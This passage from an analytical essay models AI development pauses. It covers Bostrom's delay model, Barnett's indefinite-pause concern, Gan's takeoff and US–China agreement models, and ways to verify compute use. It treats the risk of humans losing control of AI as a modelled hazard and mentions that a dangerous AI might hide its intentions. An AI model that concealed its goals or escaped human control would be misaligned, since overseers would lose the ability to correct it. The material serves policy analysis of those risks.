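If such medicine arrived during a slowdown, enforcement would account for much more of the harm from waiting. Suppose it lowered the death rate to 1 in 1,400 without superintelligence. In the basic model, people would then gain no extra years from a launch, so they would have no reason to take any AI risk. An enforcement hazard of 1% a year would give them a reason, because ending the slowdown would end the hazard. At p0 = 50% and r = 0.1, the best delay would be 17 years, close to the 16 years in Binder's model.

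Even without new medicine, the average of 40 remaining years hides large conflicts between people's interests. With the same inputs and no enforcement risk, someone with 60 years left would want to wait 13 years, while someone with ten years left would want to wait less than a month. An enforcement hazard of 1% a year would shorten the younger person's preferred delay to about nine years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait.

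Another objection is that the model might lead to endless delay. A LessWrong commenter imagined running it every year for the people then alive, who would always have an average of 40 years left. The commenter argued that if the answer is to wait three years now, it will be the same every year after that. This is wrong as long as safety research continues, because a year of progress lowers the initial risk, and putting the lower value into the formula reduces the three-year wait to exactly two.

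Bostrom gives two reasons, both left out of the formula, why the people in charge may postpone a launch indefinitely. They may put off a frightening step each time the date arrives. Or they may always be people who are neither old nor ill and would prefer to wait a few more decades, by which time a new group with the same preference has replaced them. Competition between developers would probably prevent indefinite delay. He is more concerned about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad control over the timing, and a strictly enforced worldwide slowdown would probably need one of these.

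## Barnett's indefinite pause: a slowdown that never ends

Every slowdown considered so far ends in a launch, a collapse or a catastrophe. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised, Matthew Barnett raised the possibility that governments might never lift a pause they meant to be temporary. Nobody has to die in that outcome, so how bad it is depends on the value of a world that never builds advanced AI.

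Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He meant laws that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed expiry date. He thought it much less likely that AI would never arrive, so his range can't be used as the chance of a permanent pause.

### How a temporary pause could last

Barnett described three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law because they fear AI as they now fear human cloning. They could keep extending a short pause, as Germany did when its three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident grew into a plan to close every plant. Or they could keep AI legal but regulate it so strictly that hardly anyone builds it. His example of this is American nuclear power, whose capacity has been roughly flat since 1990.

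Other moratoria were brief, such as biologists' 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research. Barnett contrasts that halt with the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing, which led to the 1963 treaty banning tests above ground. The nuclear case is less clear-cut than it looks, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. These precedents cover decades at most, so they can't show how often a ban lasts forever.

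Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause by default. If they demand proof that a system is safe, developers may be unable to supply it for decades, since a dangerous AI might hide its intentions. The overhang also gives officials a reason to put off ending the pause if they expect a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

Bostrom describes two kinds of endless postponement. Leaders may lose their nerve at each launch date, or they may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting. Either could prolong a pause even if nobody demanded proof of safety.

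Barnett also argued that a pause would become harder to maintain over time. He estimated that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 computing operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years, so even a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect in about a decade. Algorithms also improve, and small teams can do that work. Barnett concluded that holding AI back for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, though he was unsure of this.

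### Whether competition would end any pause

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that global treaties usually go unsigned or don't work, and that even voters who dislike AI would object once a ban applied to their laptops. Most participants in the debate expected any pause to be temporary. When Alexander sharply restricted developers' computing power in a forecasting tool, he could delay the arrival of advanced AI from 2040 to 2070 at most.

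But Alexander was less confident that a pause would have to end. He noted that people a century ago would have been surprised that California could almost ban building houses without a police state. Barnett replied that courts had accepted zoning by 1926, and that an AI ban, unlike a housing ban, can't tolerate exceptions, because a system trained in Switzerland would defeat an American ban. Alexander still gave some weight to the possibility that tedious rules would slow progress in chips and algorithms until civilisation lost the ability to advance, which he considered more likely than a global police state. If he is right, a pause could become permanent under fairly weak controls, so permanence and oppression are separate risks.

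More recent plans allow for the possibility that the agreement will break down. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) says collapse is the biggest danger of going too slowly under the AI Futures Project's proposed deal, and notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes a prediction that a complete halt would plausibly collapse "within a decade or so". According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the group thinks its own deal has about a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously degrading before 2040.

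A 50% chance that the pause collapses within ten years, spread evenly, is a hazard of 6.9% a year. Suppose the pause also has a 1% chance each year of becoming irreversible. Collapse would come first about seven times in eight, and the chance that the pause becomes permanent within ten years would be 6.9%, compared with 9.5% if it couldn't collapse. This is a good reply to Barnett, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. An analyst who relies on it has to include the harm from a disorderly restart in the resumption penalty.

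Competition may also be weaker than the reply assumes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium serves a state's own interests if losing control of AI would be harmful enough. A pause could then be stable without a world government, as long as leaders remained afraid. That makes a useful pause more feasible, but also a permanent one if leaders stay afraid after the danger has passed.

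### Dates, conditions and sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. MacAskill's *Idea* (2026) proposes something similar for the start of an intelligence explosion, when the United States would pause frontier development for one month while it held an international convention. The AI Futures Project instead has a target year of 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it.

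Other proposals would end the pause when a condition is met. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt backs the call for a prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public supports building it. This avoids an arbitrary date but raises Barnett's worry about proof, since the prohibition would never end if experts never agreed. With a sunset clause, it would lapse if they remained deadlocked.

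Renewal can still become routine, as the German case suggests. But if members renewed a five-year treaty nine times out of ten, it would have a 59% chance of lasting thirty years and only a 14% chance of lasting a century. The clause is therefore much better at preventing a permanent pause than a long one. But it can also end a pause before the safety work is done.

### What a world without advanced AI is worth

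Let λ be the yearly chance that a slowdown becomes irreversible, and u the value of a world that never builds advanced AI, as a share of the value of a successful launch. If governments plan to wait t years, the expected value is

V(t) = e^(−(b + λ)t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) + u · λ/(b + λ) · (1 − e^(−(b + λ)t))

The first part is the value of reaching the planned launch. The second is the value of the worlds in which the pause became permanent first. If u is zero, the second part vanishes and λ acts exactly like the annual enforcement hazard e. The planner should launch once the transition risk has fallen to

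p* = (b + λ(1 − u))/(b + λ + r)

The table uses the shared example (p0 = 20%, r = 0.1, b = 0.1% a year) and an illustrative λ of 1% a year. The last column shows the value of λ above which even a short slowdown does harm.

| Value of a world without advanced AI (u) | Best length of slowdown | Expected value | Break-even λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.0 years | 83.4% | 2.4% a year |
| 50% | 13.1 years | 88.0% | 6.4% a year |
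| 90% | 24.1 years | 94.4% | none |

For someone in the top row, who believes that nearly all future value depends on advanced AI, a permanent pause is as bad as extinction. Alexander came close to this view in *Astral Codex Ten*, where he expected a future without AI to be "short and grim", with a better than even chance of death or social collapse within a century. If that risk continued at the same rate, only one world in eight would escape it for three hundred years. But he thought these dangers would take a few generations to become critical, so he could still support a short pause.

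Views about digital minds could also put someone in the top row. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey, lists permanence among the reasons against a moratorium on creating them, since their existence might be a great moral good. Barnett goes further in a later essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, where he argues that an AI which destroyed humanity would presumably build its own civilisation, so less of the long-term future would be lost than after an asteroid impact. If that civilisation were worth half as much as a success, launching at once would be worth 90% of a success instead of 80%, and a permanent pause could be worse than a failed launch.

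In the bottom row, humanity can have a long and good future without advanced AI. At u = 90%, a permanent pause is better than launching at once, which is worth 80%, so no value of λ makes it right to launch immediately. But an analyst who uses u = 90% must expect vaccines, better institutions or other technology to reduce the background hazard. If it stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity would survive another thousand years on average, and such a world would have no value in Binder's model. To avoid counting risks twice, u should include the risks after the pause becomes permanent, and b should cover only the years before that.

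Permanence also matters a great deal to people now alive, at least on Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence would replace 40 expected years with 1,400. Using the death rates from his model, m0 before a launch and m1 after it, expected remaining life is

E(t) = 1/m0 + e^(−(m0 + λ)t) · ((1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1 − 1/m0)

In this model, everyone has 40 years of life whatever happens. A launch adds further years, which are multiplied by the chance that a person is still alive and the pause is still reversible. At p0 = 50%, r = 0.1 and λ = 1%, the best delay is 6.9 years and gives people 832 expected years. An enforcement hazard of 1% a year that killed everyone gave almost the same result, 6.8 years and 830 expected years, so on these figures losing the chance of a 1,400-year life is nearly as bad as dying now.

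The result is quite different if superintelligence adds only 20 years, the case Bostrom uses for medicine that leaves ageing mostly untreated. The best plan without enforcement risk then gives people 49.7 expected years. A 1% yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent lowers this to 48.0, while a 1% yearly chance of universal death lowers it to 43.3. People who care mainly about those now living may disagree about permanent bans largely because they disagree about how far AI would extend life.

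A constant λ doesn't fit all of Barnett's routes to an indefinite pause. If the danger is that officials refuse to lift the pause on the planned date, the risk arises only once, at the end. With u = 0, it works like a one-time shock and has the same break-even values, 16.7% for a thirty-year pause and 2.2% for a one-year pause. Even a brief pause therefore needs a credible way to end it.

Some people support a long pause only if it eventually ends. One participant in the discussion of *Deconfusing pauses* thought a moratorium of years or decades could be very valuable, "but only if we eventually lift it". Another was closer to supporting an indefinite one. The two may assign different values to u even if they agree on every other term in the formula.

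### Controls that outlast the pause

Governments could also end the pause but keep the powers they created to enforce it. Barnett feared that distrust and corruption from a long period of global policing would persist, much as East Germany's political culture outlived its communist government. Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

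None of the three standard entries fits this harm. The one-time shock doesn't grow with the length of the pause. The annual enforcement hazard is a risk of losing the whole future, but a surveillance state might spoil only part of it. The resumption penalty makes the launch more dangerous and shrinks as safety improves, but people would live under these controls even after a perfectly safe launch.

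A modeller can instead reduce the value of success. Let x be the yearly chance that the controls become entrenched, and d the share of the future's value lost if they do:

V(t) = e^(−bt) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) · (1 − d·(1 − e^(−xt)))

With x = 1% and d = 30%, the best slowdown in the shared example falls from 30.1 years to 17.4, and its expected value falls from 96.1% to 90.3%. Entering the full 1% as e would cut the slowdown to seven years, which is far too short. Entering d·x, or 0.3%, as e gives 16.5 years and is a reasonable shortcut.

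The size of d depends on how bad the controls are and how long they last. If they make life 30% worse for a century after a successful launch, people with 1,400 expected years lose about 2% of the value of their future. A century of bad government is a negligible share of a future lasting millions of years, so on the impersonal standard only controls that last almost indefinitely matter much. If the officials who run the controls also keep the pause from ending, the case belongs under λ, with a lower u because life in that world is worse.

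*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency, which can make x smaller. It notes that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. It also questions the baseline, warning that without a halt, control of superintelligence might rest with perhaps one to ten people, who could make their rule permanent.

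As with war, only the added risk of oppression should count against a slowdown. In the example, a 17.4-year pause carries a 16% chance of entrenched controls. If launching at once carried a 16% chance of an equally bad regime, and the pause removed that danger, the pause would add no net risk of oppression. Belrose and the drafters both fear permanent tyranny, but they disagree about which policy makes it more likely.

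## Gan's 18-month takeoff model: pauses measured in months

Most American proposals of late 2026 would slow AI by months, not decades. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers halted, so the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most. Over such a short period, the background hazard hardly matters, but which months the pause covers matters a great deal. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tracks the danger month by month, which makes it the best available model for pauses of this length. It represents China only as a deadline, by requiring that no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late.

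### Two sources of danger

This is the same model that produced Gan's results on computing power. It combines the state hazard of operating an AI model, which builds up every month, with the step hazard of training a stronger one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces both:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) · F′] · e^(−S)

F is capability, which runs from 0 (AI that automates coding) to 1 (AI that outperforms the top human experts), and F′ is its monthly increase. The state hazard is h(F), and the step hazard per unit of capability is k(F), which is unrelated to the resumption penalty. S is safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard of the current model and every later one. During a pause, F′ is zero, so only the state hazard remains.

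In Gan's scenario, a company working at full speed covers the whole capability range in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Better models speed up research, so the second half of the range takes only about three months, and those months account for three quarters of the total hazard. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end. A month at that final rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe. Gan counts no danger after the 18 months, assuming that an AI still under control by then could help align its successors.

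### Working through a one-year pause

If the company stops capability research for a year at the start, its computing power stays constant while its safety research continues at the usual rate. Each month of that research adds 0.086 to S, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. After twelve months, the later hazard has fallen to 35.6% of its original value, from 1.386 to 0.493.

Waiting adds little danger because the first model is fairly safe. Its hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and declines as knowledge grows, adding 0.018 over the year. The total hazard is 0.511, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40%.

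Gan fitted the model to that 40%, choosing the value of 0.086 because it makes the pause produce this result. The AI Futures Project supplied both the 75% and the 40% "for the sake of example", and its 40% described a system in which outside assessors cap each company's risk, not a pause. Gan says that applying it to a pause is a modelling assumption. Because the model assumes that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk, it isn't evidence for that claim and can only show what else would be true if the claim held.

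For one thing, safety research would have to be very productive. Gan's yearly rate is r = 1.03, about ten times the rate in the shared example and twice the r = 0.5 used earlier for Amodei's more hopeful view. With a 20% AI risk, a one-year pause could then cause a one-time shock of up to 13% and still break even, compared with 2.2% in the shared example.

### How much enforcement risk a year can carry

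Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule, so his model has no enforcement risk. His own work on competition suggests that obedience would be hard to secure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that race through the same period in 18 months, although a common rule in their joint interest would extend it to 69 months. A company under such a rule has a strong incentive to break it, so someone has to enforce it.

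The pause gives a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 25% at full speed, so the break-even shock is 1 − 0.25/0.60, or 58%. Gan also reruns his scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, reducing all the hazards in the same proportion. The table adds break-even shocks for those cases and for cases where safety research is half or a quarter as productive as he assumes.

| AI risk at full speed | AI risk after a one-year pause | Break-even shock | Research half as productive | Research a quarter as productive |
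| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 40% | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| 25% | 10% | 17% | 11% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.4% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The break-even shock depends most on the AI risk. Lowering the risk from 75% to 5% makes the break-even shock 18 times smaller, while cutting the productivity of safety research to a quarter makes it only two or three times smaller. The two earlier guesses for the shock from a worldwide ban were 1% and 15%. The pause is worth a 1% shock in every case in the table, though only just in the last one. It is worth a 15% shock at an AI risk of 75%, however unproductive the research is. At an AI risk of 25%, it is worth a 15% shock only if research is about as productive as Gan assumes, and at 10% or 5% it never is.

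Published estimates of AI risk cover most of this range. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A top Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). These estimates are for different events and periods, and few refer to an 18-month takeoff. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. If so, the break-even shocks are no better supported, since each depends on a guessed AI risk.

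For a pause this short, modeling enforcement as a one-time shock or as an annual hazard makes little difference, provided that enforcement ends with the pause. If regulators also have to police Gan's 18-month replay, the break-even annual hazard at an AI risk of 10% drops from 6.7% to 2.7%.

The resumption penalty is the factor by which a disorderly restart multiplies all later hazard. The pause breaks even at a factor of 2.8, whether the AI risk is 75% or 5%, because the penalty and the benefit shrink together as the risk falls. The break-even factor falls to 1.3 if safety research is a quarter as productive. So people who disagree about a pause because of the overhang should focus on how much safety research can achieve in a year. The size of the AI risk matters more if their main worry is a war or a coup.

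### Early and late pauses

Gan values an extra month of pause as the later hazard it removes minus the hazard incurred during that month. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117, so a short pause is worthwhile if enforcement adds less than 0.117 of hazard a month. The value falls to 0.088 by month 12 and 0.039 by month 15. It turns negative just before month 16, because the company's current model has become dangerous by then and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

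The next table applies Gan's formulas to year-long pauses with different starting dates. Computing power again stands still during the pause.

| Start of a one-year pause | AI risk, if 75% at full speed | Break-even shock | Break-even shock, if AI risk is 10% at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 0 | 40% | 58% | 6.4% |
| Month 12 | 52% | 48% | 4.9% |
| Month 15 | 67% | 25% | 2.2% |
| Month 17 | 90% | none | none |

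The change comes quickly, so a government that planned a pause for month 15 and took six weeks to impose it would make matters worse. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes a similar argument against waiting for clear danger. A driver heading for a cliff shouldn't plan to brake at the edge, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover adds that a company that pauses early gives others a reason to believe it is serious.

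The AI Futures Project, by contrast, cares most about slowing down late, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can do more of the safety work. Gan tests this with a year-long pause in which the company moves its research computing power to safety. Even if the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, pausing at the start is still best, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. Pausing late is clearly better only if, in addition, half of the early knowledge stops being useful for stronger models. The best start is then month 9, and the risk is 27% instead of 30%.

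Enforcement risk could easily cancel that gain. If a pause in month 9 carries 4.3% more enforcement risk than one at the start, the two are equally good. If the AI risk at full speed is 10%, an extra 0.3% is enough. Some extra risk seems likely, since by month 9 there is almost three times as much computing power to monitor and the company has more to gain from cheating.

### Rules that fix the delay and rules that fix the risk

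Gan compares six rules for slowing a company down or making it safer, most of them based on options the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026. Compute floors reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research (70% and 25% in the original proposal), which leaves little for building better models. A safety floor moves computing power from customers to safety and doesn't slow development. One version of the pause uses all computing power to serve customers, while the other moves the share normally used for capability research to safety. A model lag lets the company use only older models in its research, so that AI speeds up AI development less. A risk ceiling caps the monthly chance of catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors, and lets the company decide how to stay under it.

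Gan sets each rule so that it uses the full year of delay, except for the safety floor, which uses none. The table shows the risk that remains if full speed carries a 75% risk. The last column scales his results to a full-speed risk of 10% and gives the break-even shock for each rule.

| Rule | What regulators must observe | AI risk left | Break-even shock at 10% AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
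| Compute floors | How the company uses its computing power; published safety research | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Pause, with freed computing power for safety | That capability research has stopped and safety work is genuine | 20.2% | 8.4% |
| Safety floor | The same as for compute floors | 45.9% | 5.7% |
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | That nothing trains or improves models | 62.7% | 3.0% |
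| Risk ceiling | The hazard itself | 64.5% | 2.6% |
| Model lag | Which model the company uses for research | 68.2% | 1.8% |

The customer-only pause does poorly because safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed and the company then resumes with more computing power. The two rules at the top move a lot of computing power into safety research from early on. They reduce the risk by at least 15 points in all ten versions of the safety technology that Gan tries.

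The ranking of the six rules changes across the ten versions of the model, and these settings are not each rule's best design. The ceiling slows the company mainly in the last few months, so it does much better when stronger models make safety research more productive. It is the best rule in two versions and raises the risk in four others.

The rules also differ in whether they leave the risk or the delay uncertain. Floors, pauses and lags apply regardless of how dangerous the company's models are, so the dates are known in advance, but the risk is higher than planned if safety research disappoints. A ceiling fixes the monthly hazard, so disappointing research lengthens the delay instead. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months at the assumed research productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

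A longer delay doesn't always reduce risk, because even a low monthly hazard adds up over the extra months. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the ceiling raises the total risk by 20 percentage points if full speed still carries a 75% risk, while the floors lower it by 15. At half the productivity, the ceiling lowers the total risk by about 5 points if weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous, and raises it by about 7 if it doesn't.

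With an annual enforcement hazard of 0.5%, floors that last 30 months add a risk of 1.2%, while a ceiling that stretches the same development over 70 months adds 2.9%. Because the delay under a ceiling is open-ended, regulators who choose one can't know in advance how much enforcement risk they are taking on, and the risk is greatest when safety research is going badly.

In Gan's model, a regulator can promise both a ceiling on hazard and a deadline only if safety research is productive enough. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the companies' combined limit, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months for both safety work and development, so no plan can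 meet both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. The best plan he finds needs 69% of the assumed productivity. At that level, an 8% risk remains and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These thresholds stay the same at lower AI risks if the ceiling falls in proportion.

### What an enforcer has to see

Of the six rules, a pause in which all computing power serves customers is probably the easiest to check, because training and serving customers leave different electrical traces. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current that an AI chip drew and flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing forbidden training, even when the operator tried to disguise it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for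 training in the simulated power use of a whole data centre. Only one of eight ways of hiding a training run had any success, and their detector still caught at least 87% of the runs hidden that way within a day.

False alarms are a more serious problem for enforcement risk. Kimpson monitored the chip continuously and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, one monitor would raise about a thousand false alarms a year, though a single event is a poor guide to the long-run rate. Regulators would need a quick and discreet way to check an alarm before accusing anyone of cheating. A meter also misses some ways around the rule. The AI Futures Project notes that companies could stockpile training data before a pause, and that their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

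Meters help only if regulators know where the chips are. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips depends on two checks. Auditors must confirm that the computing power they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other computing power. A model lag needs a further check, because a company could use its own publicly available model, or a competitor's, to do the forbidden research elsewhere and then bring back the results.

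Compute floors and pauses with safety research raise the harder question of what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project would mostly avoid it by making companies publish the work. A company that used computing power meant for safety research to improve its models would then have to share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their newest methods out of published research, which would make the safety work less useful. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. They estimate that capping such work at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but admit that the category is hard to define precisely.

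A risk ceiling leaves the most to judgement, because nobody can measure the risk it limits. In August the AI Futures Project called it the best rule in principle, but warned that it would be easier for governments to abuse. A cap on computing power applies equally to every company, and an official who ignores a violation is fairly easy to catch, but a biased risk assessment is much harder to prove. In a November post on the same organisation's blog, Westover expects pressure for progress to prevail, so that companies would continue dangerously with official approval. The rule could also keep a safe company waiting too long. Of the six, ceilings are therefore the most likely to lead to favouritism and political control of AI companies, while a customer-only pause gives officials the least discretion.

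The rule that is easiest to police also gives one of the smallest reductions in risk. At a full-speed AI risk of 10%, a pause that puts the freed computing power into safety research is better than a customer-only pause unless its enforcement risk is at least 5.6 percentage points higher. At a full-speed risk of 5%, that threshold falls to 2.8 points. An argument between an American auditor and an American company over whether an experiment counts as safety research is unlikely to add anything close to that much risk of catastrophe, but the same argument between the US and Chinese governments might.

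Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try some form of pacing soon and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out enforcement first. A government in a hurry may well choose the customer-only pause, which the AI Futures Project recommends only as a stopgap.

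## Gan's model of a US–China agreement: enforcement that gets harder as the pause ages

If American developers paused for much longer than a year, Chinese ones would overtake them, so a long slowdown needs an agreement with China. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long such an agreement could last if neither government trusts the other, and finds that it gets harder to enforce every month even if both sides comply, because chips keep accumulating and a secret project could catch up faster. A modeller therefore has a reason to let the enforcement hazard rise with the age of the pause.

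### The five-year pause in Plan A

Gan wants any US–China agreement to pass his test, and his main example is Plan A, the policy in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and let AI advance under a shared, gradually rising limit. They then pause from 2035 to 2040, when the best systems are about as capable as top human experts. Those systems spend the pause working on alignment inside guarded data centres.

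According to *Introducing Plan A*, verification would begin with the chips. The two governments would track new chips from the factory, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them all to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The planners expect to find about 98.5% of existing chips.

The plan also makes the data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada, each within easy reach of the other country's forces. Forethought adds that the chips would stop working without regular "continue" messages from the rival government.

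Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the planners give this deal a 3–15% chance of happening. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) also considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but sees an opening for narrower cooperation. One of the planners estimates in *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* that the chance of a great future is 95% if governments carry out the ten-year plan well, 50% with a crude ten-year limit on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown.

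### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan's model has a leader and a follower, which starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader already knows:

monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap between leader and follower each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. Gan fitted the model to figures from the AI Futures Project, in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. This gives a δ of 10.6%, and diffusion at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

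In a mutual pause, both countries stop capability research and the gap between them stays the same. But their computing power keeps growing, so a project started a year later does its own research at twice the speed. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who need ten months to discover cheating would catch it in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

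### What a government gains by cheating

The second half of the model is a game between the two governments. Gan values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, with control split equally if both countries comply or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both comply, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These assumptions give each government four possible payoffs:

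- 3.2 for advancing while the other pauses
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for pausing while the other advances

Both governments would rather pause together than race, but without monitoring they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing no matter what the other does.

Monitoring can change that. If inspectors find a secret project in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let m be the monthly rate at which inspectors would find a project and w the number of months in which a response would still work. The chance that the project goes undetected for that long is e^(−mw), and cheating doesn't pay as long as

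3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

The condition holds if the chance of escaping detection is at most 68%. Inspectors therefore need to catch only about a third of secret projects in time to deter a government that calculates this way. But at that detection rate, a government that cheats anyway, because it has misjudged the odds or a new leader cares more about control, succeeds 68% of the time.

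Governments could pay for more monitoring than this minimum, but not much more. In Gan's example, monitoring at level m costs each country 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for an m above 0.056. At that level, a secret project launched on the first day would still have a 51% chance of success.

### When monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth

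As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep cheating unattractive. The table shows each country's payoff after subtracting the cost of the necessary monitoring. Racing has a payoff of 1.0.

| Age of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
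| 18 months | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff falls below 1.0 after month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. From then on, both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

If the follower has to do as much verified safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes safer and therefore worth more, which extends the limit to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to at least month 31.8, when a secret project could no longer catch up before Gan's three-year pause ends. Doubling the cost prevents any agreement. If restarting development after an alarm takes two months, the limit falls to month 10.9.

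Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year. On that assumption, the catch-up time falls to about a month by the end of Plan A's five-year pause, which would seem to rule the plan out. But the planners' own forecast for 2034 to 2040, quoted in a footnote in Forethought's critique, works out at growth of between 26% and 100% a year. With the model refitted to 58% a year, the middle of that range, cooperation lasts until roughly month 50. At 100% a year, it lasts until about month 35. Slower chip production could therefore keep the agreement going for most of the planned pause, without better inspectors.

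Another weakness of Plan A is that it publishes everyone's algorithms and lets China nearly catch up in computing power. Gan finds that agreements between near equals are harder to sustain. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either government would pay for at the original cost.

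If the two countries are exactly equal, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so the outcome depends on how large a lead it needs. If only a lead worth 12 months of progress is decisive, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. With growth of 58% a year, the same formula gives month 31.5. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement can't work even on the first day.

### How much risk the agreement removes

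Gan also simulates the risk that either country's AI causes a catastrophe, using the same state and step hazards as his 18-month model. The follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The pauses below come at the start, and safety research continues during them.

| Policy | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
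| Leader alone pauses for a year | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for a year | 27% | — |
| Both pause for two years | 7% | 79% |

The first column assumes that whichever country finishes development first can prevent a catastrophe in the other, perhaps by intervening to stop that country's development. The second assumes that the follower continues and remains dangerous because its safety work is weaker. The benefit of a two-year agreement depends heavily on which assumption is right. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, sharing safety knowledge matters a great deal. In that case, a one-year pause by the leader alone leaves a risk of 62% if the follower's own safety research is as productive as the leader's, and 47% if that research stays half as productive but the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

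In the more hopeful column, a one-year agreement is barely safer than a one-year pause by the leader alone, so it would be worth making only if it added less than about a 3% risk of catastrophe. A two-year agreement would be better than the leader's one-year pause even if it added up to a 24% risk. The leader couldn't pause for two years by itself, because the follower would overtake it after 12 months.

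These simulated risks are also much more extreme than the ones in the game. When Gan puts them into the game, the agreement can't work at first because racing carries an 80% risk. A government that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of racing, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement then works only until month 10.4.

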